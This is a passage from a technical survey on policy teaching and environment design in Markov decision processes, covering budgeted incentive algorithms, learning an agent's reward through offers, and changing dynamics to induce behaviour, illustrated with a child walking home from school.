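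V_G^π − (V* − V^π) = (V_G^π + V^π) − V*

where V_G^π is the value of π to the principal. The agent's best value without payments, V*, is the same whichever policy the principal chooses. The principal should therefore choose the policy that is worth most to both parties together. This is an ordinary planning problem with the reward R + G, and standard methods solve it efficiently.

In the original example, the joint reward is 1 at Park and 3 at Home. Going straight home is worth 3 to the family, and subtracting the child's 2 leaves 1 for the parents. With the weaker preferences, the joint reward is 1.8 at Park and 1.2 at Home, so the parents should leave the child at the park and keep the treats. The shortcut doesn't work for state payments, which can exceed the agent's opportunity cost and cannot induce every policy.

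Newer work also considers joint value. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* uses the optimal global welfare as a benchmark. In *Optimal Robust Subsidy Policies for Irrational Agent in Principal-Agent MDPs*, Hu and Tao (2026) find that the best subsidies for an imperfectly rational agent concentrate along the paths with the highest social welfare. In their main model, finding these subsidies reduces to a concave optimization in one variable. When they instead limit the agent's irrationality separately in each state, one natural version of the problem is NP-hard.

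### Approximate solutions

An NP-hard problem may still have a fast approximate method. For knapsack, rounding the numbers gives a solution as close to optimal as desired, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. Computer scientists call this a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme.

Ben-Porat and colleagues look for similar methods in policy teaching. They study undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps H, in which the principal attaches bonuses to actions. They present the first efficient algorithms with near-optimality guarantees for this problem in two classes of MDP, where finding an exact solution is still NP-hard.

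Ben-Porat and colleagues limit the sum of all bonuses offered, including those the agent never collects. This can change which policy is cheapest. The treat of 1 + 2ε for leaving the park adds only 0.5 + ε to expected discounted spending, but it adds its full value to the sum of offers. The treat for going home from School adds 1 + ε to either total. Under a limit on offers, bringing the child straight home is therefore slightly cheaper than getting it to leave the park early. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that their methods also work when the limit applies to the payments actually made.

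The first algorithm, STAR, handles trees, where each later state can be reached directly from only one state, though chance may decide which branch the agent takes. It uses the cheapest action payments, which leave the agent exactly as well off as without them. Payments further down the tree therefore don't affect the payment needed to change an action.

STAR works backwards from the ends of the tree. For each state and each possible share of the budget, it finds the action that gives the principal the most value. For each action, it subtracts the action's bonus from that share and divides the rest among the branches that may follow. It rounds bonuses up to fixed units to limit the number of shares it has to consider.

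Because of the rounding, STAR can spend up to B(1 + α) instead of B, but it gives the principal at least as much value as the best offer within B. Its running time is at most proportional to |A||S|k(|S|/α)³, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and k is the number of branches at each state. Halving α multiplies this bound by eight, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by sixteen. If the agent is willing to give up a little value for the principal's benefit, STAR can round down instead and stay within B.

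This method fails when several routes lead to the same state, because the budget for that state could differ by route. Ben-Porat and colleagues offer a second algorithm, DFAR, for these cases, but it requires every action to have a deterministic outcome. The principal can then induce a policy within budget B exactly when following it, instead of the agent's own best policy, loses the agent at most B of its own reward. DFAR works backwards through the states and records what each possible plan is worth to the agent and the principal. It discards a plan if another is at least as good for both and better for one, which leaves the Pareto frontier.

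The same picture applies to the child, although the child's problem has an infinite horizon and the parents discount the future. The frontier, written as (child's value, parents' value), consists of (2, −1), (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 2). With a budget of 0.75, the parents can choose only plans worth at least 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 to the child. The best of these for the parents is (1.5, 0.5), in which the child stops at the park and then goes home.

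In larger problems the frontier can grow exponentially, so DFAR rounds both parties' rewards to multiples of a small unit, which Ben-Porat and colleagues also call ε. If the rewards are already multiples of ε, the answer is exact. Otherwise, a budget of B + Hε guarantees the principal a value within Hε of the best it could get with B. The running time grows linearly with the number of states and actions, and roughly as H²/ε.

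Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random processes, each with five layers of ten states and ten actions per state. They drew the two parties' rewards independently from between 0 and 1 and found the true optimum by checking every path. With no budget, the principal earned 2.5 on average. DFAR did better than its guarantee at every level of rounding, and it came closer to the optimum with finer rounding or a larger budget. The results match the theory, but the processes were smaller than practical problems, and the rewards were artificial because realistic ones are hard to obtain.

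Most MDPs have both chance and shared states. If the principal pays for actions and limits its expected spending, it can treat the value that the agent gives up as a cost and look for the policy that maximizes V_G within a cost limit, which is a constrained MDP. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for finding deterministic policies under such limits. The paper is not about incentives, but its result should carry over to tasks of fixed length if the margin is negligible and the cap on single payments does not bind.

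The conversion does not cover state payments. Some related reward-design problems are much harder to approximate. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) shows that when certain actions are off limits to the agent, it is NP-hard to approximate the optimal solution to within a factor of almost the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

Part of the difficulty comes from requiring the same offer every time. If the parents' budget limits their average spending over many afternoons, they could promise a treat for going straight home on just under three days in four and offer nothing on the rest. This would cost 0.75 on average and be worth almost 1.25 to them, compared with 0.5 for the best fixed offer. Mixing offers this way is like packing a fraction of an item into the knapsack, and a linear program can find the best mixture when the principal pays for actions.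 Mixing doesn't help a principal whose budget applies to each afternoon separately.

### Without a spending limit

*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) fixes the goal instead of the budget. The principal wants to maximize the probability that the agent reaches certain states, while paying as little as possible in expectation. For example, an online retailer may want a customer to end up owning a particular set of products. The agent in the main model considers only its immediate reward, so it is much more short-sighted than the child.

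If the principal knows this agent's reward, two linear programs easily solve the problem. The price of each action is what the agent loses at that moment by taking it, plus a small margin, and this price doesn't depend on other payments. The first program finds the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, and the second finds the quickest plan with that cost. Savas and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent acts against the principal, so the margin is necessary.

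The problem becomes hard again when the principal knows only that the agent's reward is one of several possibilities and wants to minimize the worst-case cost. The agent's response to each offer then helps reveal which reward it has. If later offers may depend on earlier responses, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists consider such problems even less likely than NP-hard ones to have efficient solutions. If the principal must fix its offers in advance, deciding whether it can stay below a given cost is NP-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain.

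There is an exception when one possible type needs at least as large a payment as any other type for every action in every state. The principal can then make the offer it would make to that type, and knowing the agent's true type would not reduce the worst-case cost.

### Budgets in contract design

The knapsack problem also arises in recent work on contracts for hidden actions. The agents in these models do not plan through a sequence of states, so the results don't transfer directly to policy teaching, but they show how much budgeted problems depend on the way contributions combine. If several agents' contributions simply add up, choosing whom to reward within a budget is a knapsack problem, and *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (2025) gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for it.

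*One Action Too Many* (2025) studies agents who can each take any combination of several actions, with diminishing returns to their contributions. With a budget, no efficient algorithm can approximate the best contract, whether the principal wants to maximize profit, total reward or welfare. Earlier researchers had found efficient constant-factor approximations for profit without a budget, and for all three goals with a budget when each agent has only one action to take or leave. The difficulty therefore comes from combining a budget with several actions per agent. A constant-factor approximation is possible under a stricter condition called gross substitutes, roughly meaning that making one action more expensive never makes another less attractive.

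The principal in *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) approaches agents one at a time and must stay within its budget whatever happens, not just on average. If the number of possible outcomes is fixed, an efficient algorithm guarantees at least a sixteenth of the best achievable value. The algorithm chooses the contracts and their order in advance, and adapts only by skipping agents when too little money remains. If the numbers of actions and outcomes are both unrestricted, the best possible guarantee for n agents falls to 1/n of that value.

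## Learning the agent's reward from its responses to incentives

Parents who see their child go to the park every afternoon learn that the child likes the park at least as much as home, but not how much more. If the child's rewards are 2 at Park and 1 at Home, a treat worth a little over 1 for each step at home will bring the child back. If the rewards are 20 and 10, the child behaves the same way, but the treat has to be worth more than 10.

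The IRL constraints contain everything the parents can learn from a single observed policy. Together with the bound Rmax, they enclose a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with one dimension for each state, and the child's true reward could lie anywhere inside it. This ambiguity matters less in apprenticeship learning, where a machine learns a task from a human expert, because the machine can adopt almost any reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. A principal, however, has to add payments to a reward it cannot replace, so it needs to know the size of the reward as well as its shape. Zhang and Parkes give the example that a five-dollar discount will not sway a car buyer.

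The principal does not have to learn everything about the reward, because adding the same amount to every state's reward changes neither the agent's behaviour nor the payments it requires. For the child, only the difference between Park and Home matters. So suppose the parents know that Home is worth 1 per step, but know only that the park's reward r lies between 1 and 5. The true value of r is still 2.

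### Guess, offer and observe

Zhang and Parkes call their method active indirect elicitation. The principal asks no questions, but it changes the incentives on purpose to produce new evidence about the agent's preferences. When the principal has a fixed target, the method works as follows:

1. Find the rewards that fit all of the agent's behaviour so far and for which some admissible offer would induce the target with margin ε.
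2. Guess one of these rewards, R̂, and make an offer Δ̂ that would work if the guess were right.
3. Observe the agent's new policy. If it is the target, keep the offer and stop.
4. Otherwise, add the IRL constraints that make the new policy optimal for R + Δ̂, and return to step 1.
5. If no reward remains, stop. No admissible offer can induce the target with that margin.

A failed offer always rules out the guess behind it. If R̂ had been the agent's true reward, the target policy would have been strictly better than any other, and the agent would have followed it. The principal knows Δ̂, so the new constraints are linear in the unknown reward. They include an inequality for every state and alternative action, whereas the answer to a direct question usually gives only one.

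For the child, this becomes a one-dimensional search by bisection, in which each answer removes about half of the remaining range for r. With a treat of x for each step at Home, the child goes home when 1 + x is greater than r. If it stays at the park, the parents learn that r is at least 1 + x. Suppose they have a large budget and use a margin of 0.1. They guess the middle of the range, 3, and offer 2.2. A child with r = 4 would refuse, so the parents would learn that r is at least 3.2. They would then guess 4.1, the middle of the remaining range, and offer 3.3, which would bring the child home.

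The real child, with r = 2, accepts the first offer of 2.2. The parents stop there, although 1.2 would have been enough with the same margin. Zhang and Parkes deliberately drop the requirement that the payment be minimal when the reward is unknown. The parents could keep searching after the child accepts, because the acceptance shows that r is at most 3.2. Six exact halvings of the original range would narrow r to an interval about 0.06 wide.

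A tight budget limits this waste. With a budget of 1.5, the parents consider only values of r up to 2.3, since they could not afford to teach a child who liked the park more. They offer 0.85, which the child refuses, and then 1.275, which it accepts. A child with r = 3 would refuse both offers and a third of about 1.49. None of the values of r the parents considered would then fit its behaviour, so they would correctly conclude that their budget was too small.

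The search never removes a constraint, so a mistake by the agent can permanently exclude its true reward. Suppose the child ignores a treat of 1.5 because it plans badly, and the parents assume this is its best plan. They then rule out every r below 2.5, including the true one. A child that anticipates later offers could also mislead them on purpose, so the method assumes a myopic agent.

### Learning without a fixed target

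A principal without a fixed target has to keep looking even after the agent responds as expected, because another offer might induce a better policy. In Zhang and Parkes's method, the principal therefore records the most valuable policy so far and the offer that induced it. In each round, it looks for a possible agent reward that fits the evidence and under which an admissible offer would induce a policy worth at least κ more than the best one so far, where κ is a small positive number. It then makes that offer.

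If the agent responds as expected, the best value rises by at least κ; otherwise, the new IRL constraints eliminate the guessed reward. The best value can rise only finitely often, since no policy is worth more to the principal than its ideal one. The search ends when no remaining reward would permit an improvement of κ. The best offer found is then within κ of what the principal could achieve with margin ε if it knew the agent's reward.

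Suppose the parents can pay for actions and have a budget of 0.75. As before, a short stop at the park is worth 0.5 to them and coming straight home is worth 2. They guess r = 2 and promise 1.2 for leaving the park, at a discounted cost of 0.6. The child comes home after one step, but the parents learn from this only that r is at most 2.2. If r were 1.65 or less, they could afford to bring the child straight home with a margin of 0.1.

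The parents therefore guess that r is 1.5 and offer 0.6 for going home directly from School. The child refuses, so r is at least 1.6. They then guess 1.625 and offer 0.725. The child refuses again, so r is at least 1.725. Bringing such a child straight home would take an incentive of more than 0.75, including the required margin. The parents go back to the treat for leaving the park, which they now know is the best they can do. Without the last two offers, they could not have ruled out a much better result.

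Each round takes more computation than in the fixed-target version. The principal has to solve a mixed integer program like the one for a known reward, with the agent's reward as an additional unknown.

### How many offers the principal might need

A failed offer rules out more than a single guess. As with a known reward, an offer with margin ε still works if the principal has misjudged each state's reward by less than

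δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

If the agent does not follow the target, its true reward must lie outside a cube around the guess. The cube has one dimension for each state.

The search must end because the principal can make only a finite number of failed guesses. If the space of possible rewards is divided into cubes with sides of length δ, two guesses in the same cube differ by less than δ in every state, so a failed guess rules out any other guess in its cube. The principal can therefore make at most one failed guess per cube. This limit holds however the principal chooses its guesses, but it is enormous. Zhang and Parkes count (Rmax/δ)^|S| cubes, which is more than 10⁶⁵ for 20 states, γ = 0.7, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 4.

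The principal can guarantee far fewer rounds by guessing the centroid, or centre of mass, of the remaining rewards. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of its volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. In one dimension, each side has exactly half, as in the child's bisection.

When an offer fails, the rewards that remain form a convex set that does not contain the old centroid. A flat boundary can therefore separate the two, and everything on the centroid's side is gone. Each failure removes at least 1/e of the volume, so at most about 63 per cent remains. From this, Zhang and Parkes derive a limit on the number of rounds:

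|S| log_b(Rmax/δ), where b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58

For the 20-state example, δ is about 0.0021 and the limit is about 330 rounds. The formula uses Rmax as the width of the range of rewards. If rewards can lie between −4 and 4, the width is 8 and the limit rises to about 360. Greater patience also raises the limit only moderately, to about 490 with the original width and a discount factor of 0.99. If the parents changed their offer once a week, 330 rounds would take more than six years.

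Computing the centroid exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. A principal can instead estimate it by averaging random rewards drawn from the remaining set. With a number of samples proportional to |S|, each failed offer still removes a constant fraction of the volume with high probability, though somewhat less than 1/e. The sampling takes time proportional to |S|⁶, which for 100 states is a trillion steps per round before any constant factor. Zhang and Parkes doubt that the method would scale well to large problems.

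The logarithmic limit also depends on having a fixed target policy. If two rewards each have an admissible offer that induces the target, the average of the two offers induces it for the average of the two rewards, so the possible rewards form a convex set. Without a fixed target, two rewards may permit improvements through different policies while their average permits none, so the set need not be convex. Zhang and Parkes therefore prove only that the value-based search ends after finitely many rounds, using the argument about cubes.

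### A binary search over goal values

Zhang and colleagues later extended the method to any agent whose way of making decisions is known but whose preferences or abilities are partly unknown. The principal's goal can depend on both the agent's decision and the change that produced it, so the principal can count its payments as a cost. The principal aims for a value halfway between the best it has achieved and the lowest it believes it can't reach. It aims higher if it succeeds, and lower if no possible agent would allow it to reach that value.

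This search can correct the parents' overpayment. Suppose they value having the child come straight home at 5 minus the payment, and any other behaviour at 0. They start with r between 1 and 5, use a tolerance of 0.1 for the goal and choose offers with a margin of 0.1, always guessing the middle of the affordable range. They first aim for a value of 2.55, so they can offer at most 2.45. The search then proceeds as follows:

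| Offer for each step at Home | Child's response | What the parents learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.33 | goes home | r is at most 2.33 |
| 0.41 | stays at the park | r is at least 1.41 |
| 0.61 | stays at the park | r is at least 1.61 |
| 0.86 | stays at the park | r is at least 1.86 |
| 1.07 | goes home | r is at most 2.07 |

The parents end up paying about 1.07, compared with 2.2 when they stopped at the first success. The child's actual margin is now less than 0.1, because the parents guessed a value of r slightly below the true one. The lower payment leaves less room for the child's mistakes.

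If there are finitely many possible agents, the number of rounds is at most the number of binary search steps plus the number of possible agents. With five possible values of r and the goal range above, the limit is 6 + 5 = 11 rounds. The bound is a sum because once the evidence rules out a possible agent, that agent stays ruled out.

For continuous preferences, Zhang and colleagues use centroids again, but the principal cannot decide when to stop from the remaining volume alone, because a very thin set can have almost no volume and still contain the true preferences. They therefore move each cut back until it almost touches the rejected guess. If the goal is attainable with twice the required robustness, a small cube around the agent's true parameters then remains after every cut. Once the remaining volume is smaller than this cube, the principal can safely abandon the goal. This guarantee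 is weaker, since the principal might miss a change that works with the required robustness but not with twice as much.

The total number of rounds is at most the number of binary search steps times the logarithmic limit on rounds per step. This bound requires the set of remaining parameters to be convex at every stage. Zhang and colleagues show that the set is convex for an agent that solves a linear program, such as a traveller choosing the lowest-cost combination of routes, if the principal wants one particular decision and can change costs such as time or money.

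### Better guesses in practice

Computing centroids is slow, so Zhang and Parkes also developed a heuristic based on slack, the amount by which an inequality is satisfied with room to spare. A good guess has slack on two sides:

- Agent-side slack keeps R̂ away from the edges of the set of possible rewards.
- Target-side slack gives the target policy a comfortable advantage under R̂ + Δ̂.

If such an offer fails, it rules out a large region of rewards around the guess, most of which had still been possible. The principal therefore maximizes the smallest slack across all the constraints. Multiplying every reward by a large number would also increase the slack, so the heuristic subtracts a penalty for large rewards.

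With a fixed target, this requires only a linear program with about 2t|S||A| constraints in round t, or about 10,000 in the tenth round for 100 states and five actions. In the value-based version, the principal solves a series of mixed integer programs. The principal first chooses a reward with high agent-side slack, then finds the most valuable policy it could induce if that guess were right, and finally chooses the payments that induce a policy of that value with the most slack.

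Choosing incentives to maximise slack favours fast learning over low payments. In the child's one-dimensional problem, a larger treat always increases the target-side slack, so the parents offer their whole budget in the first round unless the penalty on large rewards is heavy. They then either learn from a refusal that their budget is too small to bring the child home, or succeed by giving the largest treat the budget allows. In larger problems, no single offer settles the question so quickly, because the principal has to divide its budget among several states.

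Zhang and Parkes tested the value-based method on the simulated walk home from school, with γ = 0.7 and ε and κ both 0.01. They compared four heuristics, in which the principal chose its guess either for agent-side slack or for the highest value it might achieve, and then either maximized the target-side slack or ignored it. They ran the heuristics on problems of increasing size, averaged the results over ten instances and stopped any search that reached 50 rounds.

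Maximizing slack on both sides worked best, averaging fewer than seven rounds at every problem size. Aiming for the highest value and then maximizing target-side slack also worked well. Aiming for the highest value alone did poorly on the smaller problems, because it often failed to induce a good policy or to eliminate many rewards early. On the larger problems, all four heuristics averaged fewer than 15 rounds.

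A second domain was a simulated advertising network, in which an advertiser tried to get a publisher to arrange a website's hyperlinks in a certain way. Zhang and Parkes report an average of around ten rounds with up to 100 states. In 2009, Zhang and colleagues tested their linear programming heuristics on the same kind of problem.

These numbers are far below the limit of about 330, but that is a worst-case limit for the centroid method with a fixed target. The principal rarely has to locate the agent's reward to within δ in every state, because it only needs an offer that works. Each response also provides many constraints, but the proof counts only one cut per response. The results are encouraging about the number of offers, but they do not show how well the method would work with people, because the simulated agents planned perfectly, kept the same preferences and revealed their whole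 policy after every offer.

### Choosing environments that reveal the reward

The principal can also learn from changes other than payments. If the parents close a path or move the park, the child's new policy adds inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) constraints on the same unknown reward. IRL researchers later developed this idea, usually to find a reward that predicts an expert's behaviour in new environments. They have no target policy or budget for incentives.

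*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who can place an agent in any environment. In one example, the agent prefers state x to state y unless x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. These distances measure how much more the agent likes x. Such an experimenter can identify a reward function over d states to within ε in a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε).

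Even this experimenter cannot resolve what the paper calls representational unidentifiability, where different rewards describe the same preferences. Suppose the parents could move the park away from School, and walking gave the child no reward. If the child still went to a park one step farther away but not to one two steps farther away, the park would be worth between two and four times as much per step as home. A child with rewards of 30 and 10 would make the same choices as one with 3 and 1, but would need ten times the payment to change them. Moving the park reveals the ratio between the rewards but not their size. A treat of known size reveals the difference between them, so a principal who wants to set payments has to include some payments in its experiments.

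Amin, Jiang and Singh study a sequence of tasks in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They point out that most earlier work used data from a single fixed environment and tried to reproduce behaviour there. They instead use several tasks to resolve the ambiguity about the reward, and aim to generalize to new tasks.

More data from one environment may not help identify the agent's reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, one layout leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than the other. A learner taught only in the less informative layout can fail in the other grid, but a learner taught in the more informative one succeeds in both.

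Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose each new environment based on what it has seen. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss compared with an agent who knows the true reward. It then asks the expert for a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest. If the largest loss is zero, the average of the possible rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment.

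A maze with three goals and several squares of lava illustrates this. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. By moving obstacles between rounds, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Randomly placed obstacles did not reveal all the goals, and some random mazes could not be solved at all.

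The benefit was less uniform in continuous control tasks, where the expert had to steer through a maze or move a simulated body. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave every method 50 demonstrations and tested it in environments where it had not seen the expert. On their scale, 0 stands for random behaviour and 100 for the expert's performance:

| Learning method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
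| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Expert's actions copied directly | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning in several environments nearly always worked better than learning in one. Choosing the environments helped in the maze and probably in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the chosen environments did slightly worse than random ones, but the differences were within the range of error. In Swimmer, copying the expert worked better than any reward-learning method. The approach also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner must compute grows with the square of the number of rounds.

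Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give what they believe are the first guarantees on the number of demonstrations needed for this kind of active learning. The expert chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones, and the learner knows how much randomness to expect. Knowing this helps the learner infer the scale of the reward, because the expert departs from the best action less often when its preference is stronger. If the learner assumed half as much randomness as there really was, it would infer rewards half as large from the same behaviour. A principal who used those rewards to set payments would offer too little.

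The learner first collects demonstrations from every environment. It then compares how much each environment would reveal about each aspect of the reward with the information it already has, and chooses the environment that would add the most information. An environment is informative about an aspect of the reward if a small change in that aspect would noticeably alter the expert's behaviour.

After the initial phase, the upper bound on the loss in the worst available environment shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The bound also depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on the number of environments. A learner that keeps cycling through all the environments has a looser bound when they outnumber those aspects. In an environment outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the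 learner collects, because that environment may depend on aspects of the reward that the available ones don't reveal.

Villin and colleagues tested their method on sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. Choosing among the environments brought no advantage when all ten revealed the same information, but it mattered much more when they differed irregularly. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.136 for the two-phase method, 0.165 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' earlier method, and 0.196 for cycling through the environments.

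In a set of 100 random mazes, a version without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Such mazes can be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded them as useless. An expert who wanders evenly through the open squares shows that none of those squares is worth more than the others. A perfect planner would reveal less, since any route is optimal when all the reachable squares are equally good.

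The version without the initial phase also did best on the irregular random environments, but the guarantee does not cover it because the proof requires a reasonably accurate estimate of the reward before the learner starts to choose. The required length of the initial phase depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for it. In the mazes, the two-phase method needed about 60 demonstrations to match the version that chose from the start.

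## Changing the environment instead of paying

Parents who want their child home earlier can offer treats, but they can also ask the park keeper to send children away or arrange for the school to use a gate that opens onto a different street. From the start, Zhang and Parkes defined environment design to include such changes, letting the principal alter the states, the available actions and the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. They worked out only the case of payment in detail and left the strengths and limits of the other methods as an open question.

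### The general framework

In 2009, Zhang and colleagues described environment design without assuming that the agent faces an MDP. Their framework has six components, which they illustrate with a website that wants its users to contribute. The child's walk home fits it too:

| Component | Website | Child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | the site | the streets, the park and home |
| Agent model | a user who maximizes utility, with certain tastes and limited time | a child who follows its best plan, with certain rewards |
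| Environment change | add, remove or move parts of the page | make it harder to stay at the park |
| Admissibility condition | keep to the template and retain the main parts | keep the park open to other children |
| Environment transition function | how the page looks after a change | how the walk home works after a change |
| Goal function | value of visits and contributions | value of where the child spends its time |

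The agent model consists of parameters θ, which describe the agent's preferences and abilities, and an agent function f, which takes θ and the environment e and returns all the decisions that the agent considers equally good. The principal knows f but may not know θ. The environment transition function F takes e and a change Δ and returns a new environment. F is different from the transition probabilities of an MDP, which are part of e.

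The goal function G can depend on θ as well as on the agent's decision and the change, so it can represent a principal that cares about the agent's welfare.

When the principal knows θ, it looks for the admissible Δ that gives the highest value of

min G(x, Δ), over all x in f(θ, F(e, Δ))

The minimum matters when the agent is indifferent between several decisions. The principal then assumes that the agent will choose the one that is worst for the principal.

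Zhang and colleagues also interpret this as a game in which the principal leads by committing to a move and the agent follows with its best response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the same interpretation to curriculum design, where a teacher selects tasks and a student learns to solve them.

### Working backwards from a decision

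Inverse optimization means finding costs that would make a given decision the best one, rather than finding the best decision for given costs. In 2001, Ravindra Ahuja and James Orlin studied a version that changes a list of linear costs as little as possible to achieve this. Similarly, the IRL constraints specify which rewards would make a given policy optimal for an agent in an MDP.

Zhang and colleagues work through the case of an agent that solves a linear program:

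minimize Σ (cⱼ + eⱼ)xⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ bᵢ for every requirement i, and lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every activity j

Here xⱼ is how much of activity j the agent does. The internal cost cⱼ measures how much the agent dislikes the activity, and the external cost eⱼ covers things like time and money. The principal can add Δⱼ to each external cost, subject to a limit for each activity and a limit on the total Σ Δⱼxⱼ at the target.

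Suppose a commuter has to make ten trips a week. Each trip costs 3 by car and 5 by bus, so the commuter drives. A city that wants the commuter to take the bus can cut the fare by a little over 2 per trip, which costs it a little over 20 a week, or add a toll of the same size to each car trip. The toll costs the city nothing, because the commuter switches to the bus and never pays it, but the commuter's weekly cost rises from 30 to 50. The original version of policy teaching rules out such penalties. Here the principal may use them unless the limits on Δⱼ forbid any increase in cost.

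To test whether a target decision is optimal, the principal looks for a price yᵢ ≥ 0 for each requirement, which is zero if the agent exceeds that requirement. It then credits each activity with the value of the requirements it helps to meet. The net cost of activity j is

cⱼ + eⱼ + Δⱼ − Σ aᵢⱼyᵢ

The target is optimal exactly when some set of prices makes this net cost zero for every activity strictly between its limits, at least zero for every activity at its lower limit, and at most zero for every activity at its upper limit. Because the target is fixed, we know which case applies to each activity, so all the conditions are linear in the unknown changes and prices.

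The principal also has to rule out ties. Zhang and colleagues require the target to stay optimal when any single cost is higher or lower by a fixed amount. The cost lists for which a given decision is optimal form a convex set, so the target also stays optimal under smaller errors in all the costs at once. This requirement adds two copies of the conditions for each activity. The conditions are still linear, so if the principal's objective is linear too, the problem is a linear program that the principal can solve in polynomial time.

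The principal still cannot induce some target policies. If the city wants the commuter to take the bus six times and drive four times, no change in the cost per trip makes that split strictly best, because the commuter either prefers the same way of travelling for every trip or is indifferent. A limit of six bus trips a week would make the split possible, but that is a constraint on the agent, and in this model the principal can change only costs.

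### Making the park harder to stay in

State payments cannot make the child strictly prefer to stop at the park for one step and then go home. A change in the dynamics can. Suppose the park keeper sometimes sends a child who tries to stay back to School, with probability p. If the child follows the plan "park first, then home", Home is worth 2, Park is worth 3 and School is worth 1.5. Trying to stay at the park once more before returning to the plan is worth

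2 + 0.5 × [(1 − p) × 3 + p × 1.5] = 3.5 − 0.75p

Going home immediately is worth 3, so it is better when p is above 2/3. At School, going to the park is still worth 1.5 and going home is worth 1. The whole plan is therefore optimal without any payment. A margin of 0.1 requires p to be at least 0.8.

The parents can even get the child to come straight home this way, if the road to the park is unreliable too. If a child who sets out for the park ends up back at School with probability q, then going home from both places is strictly best when p and q are both above 1/2. To get the same behaviour with incentives, the parents would have to pay a little over 1.

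These results are consistent with the earlier proof that a principal must pay at least what the agent gives up, because that proof assumed the agent's old plan would keep its value. Non-negative payments meet that assumption, but the keeper makes the old plan worse. The child used to get 2 from its afternoon and now gets 1.5, or 1 if it goes straight home, with no compensation. A ban on negative payments doesn't protect an agent from this kind of loss. A principal that wants to rule it out needs a separate admissibility condition, such as a minimum value for the agent.

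The calculation was easy because the keeper affects only an action that the target avoids. The values of School, Park and Home under the target therefore don't depend on p, and the inequality is linear in p. Likewise, in any MDP, if the principal alters only the transitions of actions outside the target policy, the values under the target stay fixed, and a linear program can find the smallest change. If the principal also alters the transitions of the target actions, the unknown probabilities appear inside the inverse matrix (I − γPπ)⁻¹ and the problem is no longer linear. Zhang and Parkes warn that finding the environments that induce a policy may take a lot of computation in general. However, their method for learning an unknown reward needs little modification.

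Changing the dynamics also has a limit, since it can only redirect the agent among rewards it already cares about. If every state gave the child the same reward, every plan would be worth the same however the keeper changed the dynamics, and only a payment could make the child strictly prefer one plan.

### Behaviour cultivation

Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010), in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, were the first to explicitly study changing the environment to induce a desired policy. They compare it to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Showing the child how to ride doesn't help much, and promising sweets makes the child try harder but not ride better. Training wheels work because they change how the bicycle responds, and the parent can raise them gradually.

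In their model, a teacher has a target policy for a learner but does not change the learner's rewards. The learner uses policy iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly computes the value of the current policy and uses the results to improve it. Between iterations, the teacher may change the transition probabilities. The learner doesn't know about the teacher and plans each time as if the current probabilities were permanent. The teacher can therefore predict how each change will affect the learner's next policy, and plans a series of changes that keeps the total cost low.

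The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much a probability distribution p differs from a reference distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

It is zero when the two are equal. The KL rate extends this to processes that move from state to state. If P and Q are the transition probabilities of two such processes, the rate is

Σ μ(x) D(P(·|x)‖Q(·|x))

where the sum runs over all states x, and μ(x) is the share of time that the first process spends in x in the long run.

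The teacher compares the actual process with an ideal one in which the learner follows the target policy π* in the unmodified environment. Each x is a state-action pair (s, a). In the actual process, the next pair (s′, a′) has probability Tᵤ(s′|s, a)π(a′|s′), where Tᵤ is the modified dynamics and π is the learner's current policy. In the ideal process, it has probability T₀(s′|s, a)π*(a′|s′), where T₀ is the original dynamics. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the cost splits into one term for the difference between the dynamics and another for the difference between the policies.

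Suppose an attempt to stay at the park already fails one time in ten. Raising that to two times in ten has a cost of about 0.04 per attempt, using natural logarithms. Raising it to eight times in ten has a cost of about 1.36, roughly thirty times as much. The cost is infinite if the teacher makes a previously impossible outcome possible, as the keeper does in the original example, where staying always succeeded. As with payments, a change adds to the teacher's cost only when the learner takes the affected action, so a large change to a rarely taken action adds little.

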